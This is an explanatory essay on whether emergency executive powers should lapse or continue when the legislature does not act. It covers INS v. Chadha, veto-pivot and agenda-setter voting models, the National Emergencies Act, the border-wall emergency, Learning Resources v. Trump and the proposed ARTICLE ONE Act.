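# Whether emergency executive powers should lapse or continue when the legislature does nothing

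## The two rules and the law behind them

An emergency power is an authority that a legislature grants to the executive for use when events move faster than ordinary lawmaking. Whoever drafts one has to settle, in words or by silence, how the power ends. Take a power to requisition ships. A drafter could write it like this:

- *The President may requisition privately owned ships in a national emergency, but this power ends 90 days after its first use unless Congress has enacted a law renewing it.*

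Or like this:

- *The President may requisition privately owned ships in a national emergency until Congress enacts a law ending this power.*

If Congress never votes, the first clause bars the President from taking any more ships from day 91, while the second lets him and his successors keep taking them, even ten years later.

The first clause is a default-to-stop rule, under which an executive power ends on a set date or event unless the legislature votes to renew it. The second is a default-to-continue rule, under which the power goes on until the legislature votes to end it. A power lapses when it ends through the passing of time, without a vote. The choice between the rules matters largely because of legislative inertia, the tendency of a legislature not to decide because its members disagree, run out of time or would rather not vote.

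Between 1940 and 1952, Congress tried both rules on the power to let a deportable foreigner stay in the United States. The Supreme Court recounts the history in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). From 1924, such a person could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a statute for one named individual. In 1937, Representative Dies complained that the House had just spent more than five hours on four of these bills without disposing of any. In 1940, Congress let the Attorney General suspend deportations unless both houses voted to disapprove. In 1948, it changed the rule so that he could cancel a deportation only if both houses voted to approve. Within a year, the House Judiciary Committee reported that voting on many thousands of cases annually was "not workable", and in 1952 Congress returned to a disapproval rule, this time letting either house object alone. The approval rule failed because there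 were too many cases to vote on, which is weak evidence against using such a rule for an emergency power, which may need only one vote.

### The range between the two rules

Many designs fall between the two ship clauses. The strictest requires the legislature to approve each act before the executive takes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), a guide for drafters, notes that the executive then cannot respond quickly, and that competing business may keep Congress from voting even on a proposal that most members favour. The delay may rule this design out in an emergency.

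A time limit on each use of a power avoids that delay because the executive can act at once. The action then expires after a fixed period unless the legislature approves it. For the ships, each requisition would expire after 90 days, but the power to requisition would remain for later use. The Impoundment Control Act similarly lets the President, in some circumstances, withhold funds that he has asked Congress to cancel, but only while Congress considers the request. The War Powers Resolution also sets a time limit on the use of troops. The weakness of such limits is that, unless the clause forbids it, a President can replace an expired order with a new one based on the same facts.

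A sunset clause sets the date on which a statute, or a power in it, expires. The Congressional Research Service explains that the authority then ends regardless of when or how the executive used it, and that Congress need not review any particular use before then. A sunset is therefore a default-to-stop rule for the power as a whole, but each use during the term goes ahead without a vote.

American states have tested sunsets widely, but on agencies and licensing boards rather than emergency powers. According to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002), the movement began with Colorado's sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version of it by 1982. Twelve of the 36 had given up the process by 1990, for reasons that included the cost of the reviews, lobbying by interested parties and fewer terminations than supporters had expected. Texas, one of the more successful cases, reported in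 2001 that it had abolished 44 agencies since 1978. Because the states combined expiry dates with formal reviews, their record cannot show what a deadline alone would do. It does show that every round of renewal takes legislative time, and that some legislatures eventually refuse to keep doing it.

Under a waiting period, by contrast, the executive reports a proposed act to Congress, waits a set number of days, and may then proceed unless Congress has passed a law to prevent it. Lawyers call this "report and wait". The Supreme Court approved the device in 1941 for the rules of civil procedure in federal courts, and in 1973 Congress used such a pause to hold back proposed rules of evidence, which it later revised. Congress often adds fast-track procedures, such as limits on debate and a way to force a measure out of committee. These help when Congress is short of time, but much less when members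 disagree or would prefer not to go on record.

The most lasting emergency powers have no end date and continue until Congress repeals them by ordinary legislation. Emergencies under the National Emergencies Act come close to this because the President can renew them each year.

### Resolutions, vetoes and overrides

Each of these designs depends on what counts as a vote of the legislature, which in the United States depends on the form of the measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) describes the forms. A joint resolution must pass both houses in identical text and then goes to the President, unless it proposes a constitutional amendment. Once enacted, it has the same force as any other statute. A concurrent resolution also needs both houses but does not go to the President or make law. Congress uses it for shared business such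 as adjournments and the annual budget plan. A simple resolution needs only one house and normally deals with that house's own affairs.

The President may sign a joint resolution or veto it. A vetoed resolution becomes law only if two-thirds of each house pass it again, which is called an override. James Madison worried that members of Congress would avoid the veto by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", and the Constitutional Convention added a clause that sends those to the President too.

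For half a century, Congress and successive Presidents nevertheless worked around that clause by agreement. They used the legislative veto, a statutory power for one or both houses to cancel an executive act without the President's signature. *The Legislative Veto* (Fisher, 1993) traces the idea to the White House. President Hoover wanted to reorganise the executive branch without steering bills through Congress, and in 1932 Congress agreed that his orders would take effect after sixty days unless either house disapproved. This arrangement moved the burden of acting from the President to Congress, but left Congress an easy way to act. Hoover issued eleven orders that December, after losing the election, and in January the House rejected all of them with one resolution.

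In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt asked for authority to reorganise the executive branch, subject to disapproval only by joint resolution, which he could veto. The House balked, and within days Roosevelt accepted disapproval by concurrent resolution, which he could not veto. During the Second World War Congress put similar terms in several emergency statutes, including the Lend-Lease Act and the First War Powers Act, so that it could end the President's powers by concurrent resolution. The Supreme Court later cited a count of 295 such procedures in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975.

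### *INS v. Chadha*

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation on grounds of hardship and good character, and the executive reported the suspension to Congress. Under the 1952 law, either house could object until the end of its next session. If neither did, the Attorney General had to cancel the deportation. Neither house objected for a year and a half. Three days before the session ended, the House passed a resolution objecting to six of the 340 cases a committee had reviewed, including Chadha's. Members had no printed text, held no debate and took no recorded vote. The resolution went neither to the Senate nor to the President.

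Chadha sued, and in 1983 the Court ruled for him, seven to two. Chief Justice Burger, writing for six justices, reasoned that the House's resolution was legislation because it changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, and that legislation must pass both houses and go to the President. Justice Powell agreed with the result, but on the narrower ground that the House had in effect judged an individual case. Two weeks later the Court affirmed, without an opinion, a decision against a two-house veto, so a vote of both houses was not enough either unless the measure also went to the President.

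The Court also left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations in force without the veto. Lawyers for Congress had argued that if the veto was invalid, the power had to fall with it. The Court reasoned that the immigration statute contained a clause preserving the rest of the law if any provision was invalid, and that the power could operate without the veto. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that Congress would not have wanted to give the power without the check. The Court later left the rest of the Airline Deregulation Act in force without its legislative veto, and lower courts have generally done the same with other statutes.

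So the executive kept many powers that Congress had granted on the condition that one or both houses could cancel them. Without that condition, the powers continued until Congress enacted a law to end them, over a presidential veto if necessary, and Congress had never voted to grant them on those terms.

Fisher describes one exception, a case brought by the city of New Haven, in which federal courts held that the President's authority to defer spending was invalid along with the one-house veto attached to it, because Congress would not have granted the authority without the veto. A drafter can secure that outcome in advance with an inseverability clause, which ends the power if a court strikes down the check on it. The Congressional Research Service recommends that legislators consider such a clause whenever they write a veto into a bill.

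Congress repaired some of the affected statutes but chose different defaults. For executive reorganisation, it required a joint resolution of approval, so a plan would fail if Congress did nothing. This rule was so demanding that the Reagan administration did not ask Congress to renew the authority when it expired. For national emergencies, Congress instead required a joint resolution to end the emergency, so the default was still for the emergency to continue.

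Approval rules carry a smaller legal risk. The REINS Act, a proposed bill, would require Congress to approve major regulations before they take effect. Critics argue that this amounts to a legislative veto, because one house could block a rule by not voting. Defenders answer that Congress would merely be declining to enact a proposal. No court has decided the question, because Congress has never passed the bill. It is probably safer to withhold the authority until Congress approves than to grant it and make each use conditional on approval.

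Congress has also kept enacting legislative vetoes, even though they no longer have legal force. One survey that the Congressional Research Service cites counted nearly 1,000 new ones between the ruling and the end of 2013, many of them requiring a committee's consent. Agencies often comply because they need money from the same committees every year. That is a real check on a department's budget transfers, but probably a poor one on emergency powers because, as Fisher observes, Presidents can risk confrontations with Congress that agencies cannot.

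The difficulty of taking a power back came up again in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the President to impose tariffs. In a concurring opinion, Justice Gorsuch contrasted Congress with a private employer, who can withdraw an agent's authority at will (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Congress has to pass a bill, which a President has every reason to veto. Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, calls this a structural problem because a bare majority can grant a power, but taking it back will probably require a supermajority. Lawfare counters that Congress has other tools for resisting a President, even one who threatens a veto.

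### Authority and activity

Both rules act on the legal authority for an activity, and the activity itself can end before or after that authority does. In the ship example, the President loses the power to requisition more ships on day 91 under the first clause, but the clause does not specify whether he must return those he already holds. The navy might also keep the same ships at sea by chartering them under ordinary purchasing law. Under the second clause, the power can remain in force while the ships sit in port because Congress has provided no money for crews.

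The deportation power shows the same gap. If it had expired in 1980, the Attorney General could not have suspended any more deportations, but people whose cases he had already closed would presumably have remained permanent residents. A drafter who wants an activity to stop must therefore address not only the expiry date but also what the executive has already taken or begun, and any other law under which the work could continue.

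## Work out who has to win a vote under each rule

The number of votes needed to keep or end an emergency power depends on whether the power lapses or continues by default. Suppose every seat in Congress is filled and every member votes, for a total of 435 votes in the House and 100 in the Senate.

Under the default-to-continue clause for ships, a President who wants to go on taking them will veto a joint resolution that tells him to stop. An override would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the President keeps the power if either 146 representatives or 34 senators side with him. Before *Chadha*, Congress could have written the clause so that simple majorities of the two houses could end the power.

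Under the default-to-stop clause, the President needs Congress to pass a renewal, which takes 218 representatives, 51 senators (or 50 and the Vice President, who breaks ties) and his own signature. A majority of either house can block the renewal. A smaller group of senators can often block it too by filibuster, which means keeping the debate open. Closing the debate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can prevent a final vote and let the power lapse, even if the President and every other member of Congress want to renew it.

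| Rule, with a President who wants the power | Who can keep it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Default-to-continue | The President with 34 senators or 146 representatives | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Default-to-stop, no filibuster | The President with a majority of both houses | A majority of either house |
| Default-to-stop, filibuster available | The President with 218 representatives and 60 senators | A majority of the House, or 41 senators |

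Absences lower these numbers somewhat, because an override needs two-thirds of the members voting. The counts also apply only once a measure reaches the floor. If the leaders of one house never schedule it, the default takes effect without a vote.

### Approval and disapproval procedures

The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 guide for drafters compares the same two defaults for a single executive act. The act either goes ahead unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, or waits until Congress passes one of approval. The Service expects most disapprovals to need two-thirds of both houses, because the President probably supports the act and will veto the resolution. A fast-track procedure can remove the filibuster, cutting the votes needed for first passage in the Senate from 60 to 51, but overriding a veto there would still take 67.

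They list four situations in which disapproval can work anyway:

- A new President may be glad to cancel a predecessor's act. Congress has used the Congressional Review Act, a statute for overturning agency rules, in this way.
- The act may come from a body whose policy the President does not control, such as the government of the District of Columbia.
- The President may support the act but decide that a veto would cost him too much politically.
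- Opposition in Congress may be large enough to override him.

A change of President helps only if Congress can wait for one. Until then, opponents of an emergency power need either the President not to veto their measure or two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

A veto is unlikely under an approval procedure, since the executive made the proposal. The Congressional Research Service concludes that acts subject to approval are more likely to match what Congress wants. Its reservations are the delay, the crowded calendar and the legislative time that frequent proposals use up.

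Whether a rule matches what Congress wants also depends on who writes the text. Fast-track procedures often prescribe the exact wording of the resolution and limit amendments, so members may be able to vote only on the executive's proposal. Some statutes allow a single amendment to switch the resolution between approval and disapproval, but members still cannot rewrite the proposal. Two models from political science help show how much this matters.

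### Pivotal voters

Congress can usually grant more or less of a power. For instance, it could let the President take any ship or only tankers. Krehbiel (2008), in a chapter reprinted from his 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*, arranges such policies along a line, in a theory he calls "unabashedly elementary". He argues in the book that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that overrides a veto or stops a filibuster, not the one that completes a simple majority.

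Every member has a favourite point on the line and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. Magazinnik's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, give the order of decisions. The median legislator, who has as many members on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or accepts current policy. The senator who would cast the sixtieth vote needed to end a filibuster then decides whether to end it. The President signs or vetoes the bill. After a veto, the member whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority decides whether to override it.

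Krehbiel treats Congress as one chamber. *Pivotal Politics* (1999), his article-length version of the theory, defends this simplification for cases where the two houses have similar preferences. The article illustrates current policy with an income tax that has no expiry date. When a flat-tax bill fails in the Senate, the old tax remains, which makes this a default-to-continue rule. One can model a default-to-stop rule by keeping the same players and changing only what happens if the bill fails.

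Take a scale of executive authority from 0 (none) to 10 (unlimited), with the players at these points:

- The filibuster pivot is at 3. She is the 41st senator counting from those who want the least authority, so a bill that raises authority cannot reach 60 votes without her.
- The median is at 5.
- The override pivot is at 8. She is the 67th counting from the same end, so a bill that cuts authority cannot reach two-thirds without her.
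- The President is at 9, and so is current policy.

If the power continues until Congress ends it, the steps are as follows.

1. If Congress passes nothing, authority stays at 9.
2. The median would like 5, but the President vetoes any cut because 9 is his favourite point.
3. Congress must therefore satisfy the override pivot. Her favourite, 8, is 1 away from current policy. She will accept a cut to 7, which is also 1 away, and refuse anything lower. (Krehbiel assumes that a member who finds two options equally good votes for the bill.)
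4. The median proposes 7, the President vetoes it, and Congress overrides him.

Congress settles on 7, two points above what its median member wants. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book on policy from Carter to Clinton, describes Democrats making the same calculation under President Bush. If he opposed their bill, they could weaken it until enough members would vote to override his veto.

Now suppose that the power lapses without a renewal, and that Congress writes the renewal bill.

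1. If Congress passes nothing, authority falls to 0.
2. The median proposes 5.
3. The filibuster pivot is 3 away from 0 and only 2 away from 5, so she votes to end the debate.
4. The President is 9 away from 0 and 4 away from 5, so he signs.

Congress gets 5, exactly what the median wanted. The change of default has moved the outcome by two points although nobody's views have changed.

The result under the continuing power depends on where authority starts. If current policy were 8 instead of 9, the override pivot would already have her favourite and would refuse any cut. The President would keep 8, which is more than the 7 he is left with after starting at 9. In this example, Congress cannot move a policy that lies anywhere from 3 to 8. Magazinnik's notes describe this kind of gridlock over a family-leave bill. Existing law lay between the median and the override pivot, so the President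 could veto the bill without being overridden. An executive with a continuing power is therefore in a strong position as long as it goes no further than the override pivot likes.

Opponents also cannot count on an election to solve the problem. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) derives gridlock from supermajority rules and finds that it occurs whether one party controls both branches or the parties split them.

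### Who writes the renewal bill

The result of 5 under the default-to-stop rule depends on Congress being free to write the bill. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed what happens when one person, whom they call the agenda setter, controls the proposal. Their typical case is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. She makes one proposal, and if the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already fixed by law, such as zero or last year's budget. Voters who would prefer a budget between the proposal and the fallback cannot vote for it, because nobody else can propose it.

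If the fallback is already at or above what the median voter wants, no larger budget can pass, and the setter does best to propose no change. A President with a continuing power at 9 is in this position and would prefer no vote. If the fallback is below what the median voter wants, the setter can get more than the median voter wants. A lower fallback lets her get more, or at least no less.

In their example of how a bad fallback affects a vote, a highway department offers to replace an old bridge, and three voters decide by majority. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the majority will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, the majority approves one so expensive that all three voters would have preferred to spend less.

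A President can be in the superintendent's position if his allies control the floor and allow a vote only on a "clean extension", which renews the power unchanged. On the 0-to-10 scale, the outcome is still 0 if the extension fails to win a simple majority.

1. The median, at 5, is 5 away from 0. She will accept anything up to 10, which is equally far away.
2. The President's allies offer 9. It is 4 away from her favourite, so she votes for it and it passes.

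The President keeps everything he had. The default-to-stop rule here has produced an outcome that the median member of Congress likes less than the 7 Congress could have forced on the President under a default-to-continue rule.

If the bill needs 60 votes, the filibuster pivot decides.

1. At 3, she is 3 away from 0, so she will accept anything up to 6.
2. A clean extension at 9 is 6 away from her, and she blocks it.
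3. The President's allies have to cut the bill to 6, and it passes.

So the filibuster, which opponents can use to end the power, also limits what the power's supporters can ask for. A fast-track procedure that removes the filibuster and bars amendments would return the outcome to 9.

The President's allies can get more from a renewal bill when a lapse would be worse for the members whose votes they need. Suppose that an abrupt lapse also causes disruption, which every member dislikes as much as 3 more points of distance. The filibuster pivot would now accept anything within 6 points of her favourite, so the clean extension at 9 passes even with 60 votes required. If Congress writes the bill, the same disruption changes nothing, because a bill at 5 would have passed anyway. A disruptive lapse strengthens whoever writes the renewal bill, so a drafter who cannot be sure that Congress will write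 it should be wary of making the lapse more disruptive than necessary.

One remedy is to let the lapse leave some authority in place. The table gives the outcome for three fallbacks, without the added disruption.

| Authority left after a lapse | Congress writes the bill, 60 votes needed | Executive writes it, simple majority | Executive writes it, 60 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
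| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With a fallback of 2, the filibuster pivot's preferred level is only 1 away, so she will accept nothing above 4, whoever writes the bill. With a fallback of 4, she refuses any increase, so the power drops to 4. As the fallback rises towards the median, the executive gains less from controlling the text, though it still gains something if a simple majority is enough. The drawback is that the median, who wants 5, can no longer get it past a filibuster.

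Romer and Rosenthal applied their argument to sunset laws, though they warned that this went beyond their formal model. Bills then before Congress would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. The bills were meant to eliminate outdated programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal thought they might strengthen the agencies. If committees had too many reviews to handle, members would relax their scrutiny of programmes whose funding a majority would never let fall to zero, and an agency could use the threat of losing all its funding to get a larger budget. For important areas of spending, they recommended a fallback level of funding above zero.

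This mechanism is plausible, but their paper does not show how large its effect is. They proposed to test it on school districts in Oregon, where state law let each district raise a sum based on its 1916 spending without asking the voters. Districts with a low base, many of which faced a fallback of zero, should have ended up spending more than similar districts with a high base. In 1978 they were still developing the test. They also noted that legislators have more opportunities than referendum voters to trade votes and propose alternatives.

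### When one vote sets the next default

These calculations each cover a single vote, but an emergency power may come before Congress many times. Under a default-to-continue rule, whatever Congress grants today becomes the status quo in the next dispute. A member who foresees this may vote against a power she would otherwise support.

Suppose that the President has no authority yet and that a crisis lasting one year raises what every member wants by 3 points. The filibuster pivot now wants 6, and the median wants 8 and proposes it. For that year the filibuster pivot would gain from voting yes, because 8 is 2 away from what she wants and 0 is 6 away. When the crisis ends, she wants 3 again. If the power continues until Congress ends it, it will stay at 8 because the override pivot is content there, and the filibuster pivot will be 5 away from what she wants in every calm year. If she had blocked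 the grant, Congress would have settled on 5 once the crisis ended, which is only 2 away. She gains 4 points in the crisis year and loses 3 in each calm year after it, so by the second calm year she would have done better to refuse.

If the power expires when the crisis ends, she can vote yes, because Congress will then write a new one at 5. Automatic expiry can therefore make it easier to grant a strong power in an emergency, which executives who resist sunset clauses may overlook. The benefit shrinks if she expects the executive to control the renewal. If a simple majority can pass an unchanged extension, she will be stuck at 8 even with an expiry date.

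*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general reason to worry about control of the text. In its model, the agenda setter can make a series of proposals, each tailored to the policy that earlier votes have left in place. Although voters look ahead and the setter cannot commit to later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. If that held for emergency powers, the choice between the two rules would matter far less than the choice of who may propose.

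Their result requires a condition they call manipulability, which holds when there are enough different policies for the setter to play voters off against each other, as in dividing a budget. It fails on the 0-to-10 line, because once authority is at 5, a majority will refuse any increase, however many times the setter asks. A renewal bill about a single power is probably more like the line than the budget, but the setter's prospects improve as she gets more to trade.

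### Where the models fail

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the model he built with Romer puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Krehbiel's theory is also restrictive. Magazinnik lists the assumptions that might break it, including that there are no parties or interest groups, that bills can be freely amended, and that disagreement falls along a single dimension.

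Party discipline can change the result a good deal. If party loyalty keeps 34 senators with the President whatever they think of the power, the override pivot effectively moves from 8 to 9, and Congress can't cut the power at all. If loyalty keeps 41 senators in the other party against any renewal, the power lapses, even though many of them would have preferred a bill at 5 to 0.

Krehbiel's defence in 1998 was that two competing parties roughly cancel each other out. *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking* (Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman, 2015) examines that claim with three models. In the first, only the majority leader can propose bills and trade favours for votes, and policy moves away from the median towards the majority party. In the second, the minority can also offer a single amendment, which makes the outcome more moderate. In the third, both leaders can trade favours. Even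 a minority with far fewer resources then restrains the majority, and evenly matched parties very likely end in gridlock. Since gridlock leaves the default in force, the choice between the two rules should matter most when the parties are closely balanced.

The models also assume that members are willing to vote. According to LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*, a simple majority of senators could change the filibuster, but members of the majority party defend it partly because they see the risk in casting the deciding vote. The 60-vote threshold is therefore less fixed than the two-thirds needed for an override, which the Constitution sets. A majority that badly wanted a clean extension could lower the threshold to 51, which would raise the outcome in the example from 6 to 9. Members who would rather not vote are comfortable under a default-to-continue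 rule, because they can complain about the power without acting on it. Under a default-to-stop rule, the power ends if they don't vote, so some will look for a way to renew it without a separate vote.

The usual way to win enough votes for a renewal is to put it in a larger bill. A senator must then weigh the whole bill against losing all of it. If the filibuster pivot would accept a renewal no higher than 6 in a separate bill, but values the rest of a defence bill at 3 points on the scale, she will accept a renewal at 9 inside it. Forty-one senators who could defeat a separate renewal bill may therefore let the renewal through in the larger one. Neither model includes this, because Romer and Rosenthal set vote-trading aside and Krehbiel's line covers only one subject.

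A drafter can require a separate vote on renewal, but a later Congress can still renew the power through ordinary legislation. The Congressional Research Service, quoting the Supreme Court, notes that one Congress cannot bind the next, which may repeal the earlier statute or exempt a new law from it.

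## Check what it takes to end a power that never lapses

The National Emergencies Act is the main American example of a rule that lets emergency powers continue by default. When the President declares a national emergency, he gains access to special powers that Congress has written into other laws. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said there were more than 130 such provisions at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024). They include powers to freeze Americans' assets without going to court, control domestic transport and shut down communications facilities.

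Congress passed the Act in 1976 because old emergencies had never ended. In 1973 a Senate committee found four still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, according to Little, writing for History.com. The Act ended all four and placed three limits on new ones. Congress could cancel an emergency, each emergency would expire after a year unless the President renewed it, and both houses had to meet every six months to consider ending it. For more than forty years, the houses failed to hold those meetings.

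### The vote to end an emergency

As first written, the 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needed only simple majorities in both houses and which the President could not veto. A year later Congress put a matching clause in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block trade and freeze property in response to foreign threats. *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, an essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that senators could not filibuster these resolutions because the 1976 Act required each house to vote.

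*Chadha* invalidated that procedure, and in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Members can still force a vote, but ending an emergency that the President wants to keep now requires overriding his veto. Congress never updated the matching clause in IEEPA, which still refers to a concurrent resolution.

### The yearly renewal

By law, every emergency still expires after a year. The President can prevent this without a vote in Congress by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sending it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary.

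The expiry date does protect against forgetfulness, which was part of the problem in 1973. An emergency that no President cares about will end without anyone acting. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists five that apparently ended this way, including the swine flu emergency of 2009.

The annual notice requirement does not restrain the President when Congress disagrees with him. A legislative check would require him to get someone else's agreement, but he can renew an emergency on his own. If Congress does nothing, the emergency can continue for decades as long as Presidents keep sending notices. Even a late notice seems to matter little. According to the Brennan Center, one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the President issued his notice fourteen months after the previous one, yet that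 emergency was still in force in 2026.

The same list covers all 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. According to its notes, 47 were in force on that date.

| Declared | Number declared | Still in force, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 28 | 6 |
| 2000–2009 | 17 | 9 |
| 2010–2015 | 11 | 9 |
| 2016–2020 | 13 | 8 |
| 2021–2024 | 10 | 8 |
| 2025–June 2026 | 12 | 7 |

The true figure may be slightly higher because the notes for another six show neither an end nor a renewal. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property, and just over half have lasted at least eleven years. The total has been rising. It was 34 in 2019, according to *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*, a statement from the watchdog group POGO, and 43 in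 2024, according to Goitein.

Emergencies under this rule almost always end because a President no longer wants them. Of the 38 that had clearly ended by June 2026, Presidents revoked 32, sometimes to merge one emergency into another. Five expired without a notice of continuation. Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, by a joint resolution that took effect in April 2023. President Biden signed it after he had already announced that he would let the emergency end in May.

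### The border wall

In February 2019, after losing a budget fight with Congress, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get money for a wall. Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that no President in earlier decades seems to have imagined using emergency powers this way.

The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency. The Senate agreed by 59 to 41, even though the President's party controlled it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 in March to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, but Trump vetoed it and Congress again failed to override him.

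Under an approval rule, either house's vote alone would have ended the emergency, because only 182 representatives and 41 senators supported it. Some members might have voted differently, though, because a senator who expects a veto can oppose the President without being held responsible for stopping the wall.

The emergency ended only when the president changed. Trump renewed it on 15 January 2021, five days before he left office, and Biden terminated it on his first day. Trump reinstated it on 20 January 2025 and renewed it a year later. Congress did not have to vote on any of these steps.

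### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

Courts can sometimes remove a power that Congress cannot. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a 2026 Supreme Court case, concerned tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025 after declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He used IEEPA to impose duties of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10% on most goods from China, and later at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He also changed the rates at will, raising the trade-deficit duty on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% less than a week after setting it, and to 125% the next day.

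IEEPA allows the President to "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Congress has always been explicit when it delegates tariff power to the President. The government could not identify another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

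Three of the six justices, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear wording before concluding that Congress has delegated a highly consequential power. They noted that no President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the half century since its enactment. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

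In his concurring opinion, Gorsuch defended the major questions doctrine by pointing to the President's veto. If the Court reads a doubtful statute in the President's favour, he wrote, the power may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". He accepted that Congress might use its control of spending to influence the President, or even to persuade him not to veto, but still thought that taking a power back would be hard. Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, calls this the retrieval problem and notes that Gorsuch returned to it several times in answering his colleagues. Amar and Edwards (2025) had similarly argued in a brief to the Court that delegations are most worrying when Congress would find them difficult to reclaim.

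In effect, Gorsuch wanted judges to decide doubtful cases against the President, because wrongly allowing him a power is much harder to correct than wrongly denying him one. If the Court wrongly denies him a power, he can ask Congress for it and will sign the bill if it passes. This argument is persuasive for unclear statutes but doesn't help with clear ones. IEEPA, for example, plainly lets the President freeze foreign property, and the ruling made it no easier for Congress to take that power back.

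 IEEPA plainly lets the President freeze foreign property, for example, and that power is as hard to retrieve as it was before the ruling.

The ruling did not end the emergencies either. Trump ended the tariffs by executive order the same day and turned to temporary tariffs under another statute. On 24 March 2026 he renewed the trade-deficit emergency, so he can still use it for other measures that IEEPA allows.

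### Proposals to reverse the default

A Legal Planet essay proposes bringing back the legislative veto. It argues that the Speaker of the House can now tell members that voting to repeal a tariff is pointless because the President will veto the repeal. The Speaker would lose that excuse if Congress could end the tariff by concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. But the Supreme Court would have to overrule *Chadha*, or the country would have to amend the Constitution. An approval rule requires neither, because the President signs the resolution that continues his power.

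The leading proposal of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill to amend the National Emergencies Act. It would work like this:

1. The President declares an emergency and names the statutory powers he intends to use.
2. He can use them for 30 days.
3. The emergency then ends unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution approving it. Any power that Congress leaves out of the resolution ends as well.
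4. An approved emergency lasts for a year. To renew it, the President must issue an order and Congress must enact another joint resolution.

If Congress does not approve an emergency, the President cannot declare another over the same circumstances during the rest of his term. If an attack or other emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start when it next convenes.

Any member could introduce the resolution, and a committee could hold it for only ten days. Limits on debate would prevent a filibuster, so simple majorities of both houses could approve an emergency, and a majority of either house could end it by voting no. Members could amend the resolution only by changing which of the President's chosen powers it approves.

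That last provision partly solves the problem of the clean extension, which let the President's allies get 9 on the 0-to-10 scale. If the median member can strike out individual powers, she can bring the result closer to the 5 she wants. The bill also provides that approval grants no new statutory authority, which should make it harder for a President to cite the vote as proof that Congress shares his reading of a doubtful law.

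Versions of this bill have had support from both parties for years. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) described a Senate version that would "invert" the existing rule, and POGO reported that a committee had approved it by 12 votes to 2. A House committee approved another version in September 2024 (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, introduced the current version on 20 August 2026. *H.R. 10132 (119th)* (2026), on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, shows it in committee.

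The President can veto this bill too, so its supporters need a President who is willing to sign it, a place in a larger bill that he can't risk vetoing, or enough votes to override a veto.

It also makes a large exception for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, which would stay under the present rule and need only the President's yearly renewal. The Brennan Center lists only three of the 47 emergencies in force as not involving IEEPA. Some of the others also rely on other laws, so the new rule would cover them, but most of the 47 would probably be exempt. The trade-deficit emergency behind the 2025 tariffs would probably have been exempt too.

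In the Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), Cohen objects that an emergency from the Carter administration is still in effect. That emergency is the freeze on Iranian property, and the bill's exception would apparently exempt it from the new renewal rule. This is not certain, because the clause that applies the rule to existing emergencies does not repeat the exception.

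### The case for leaving the default alone

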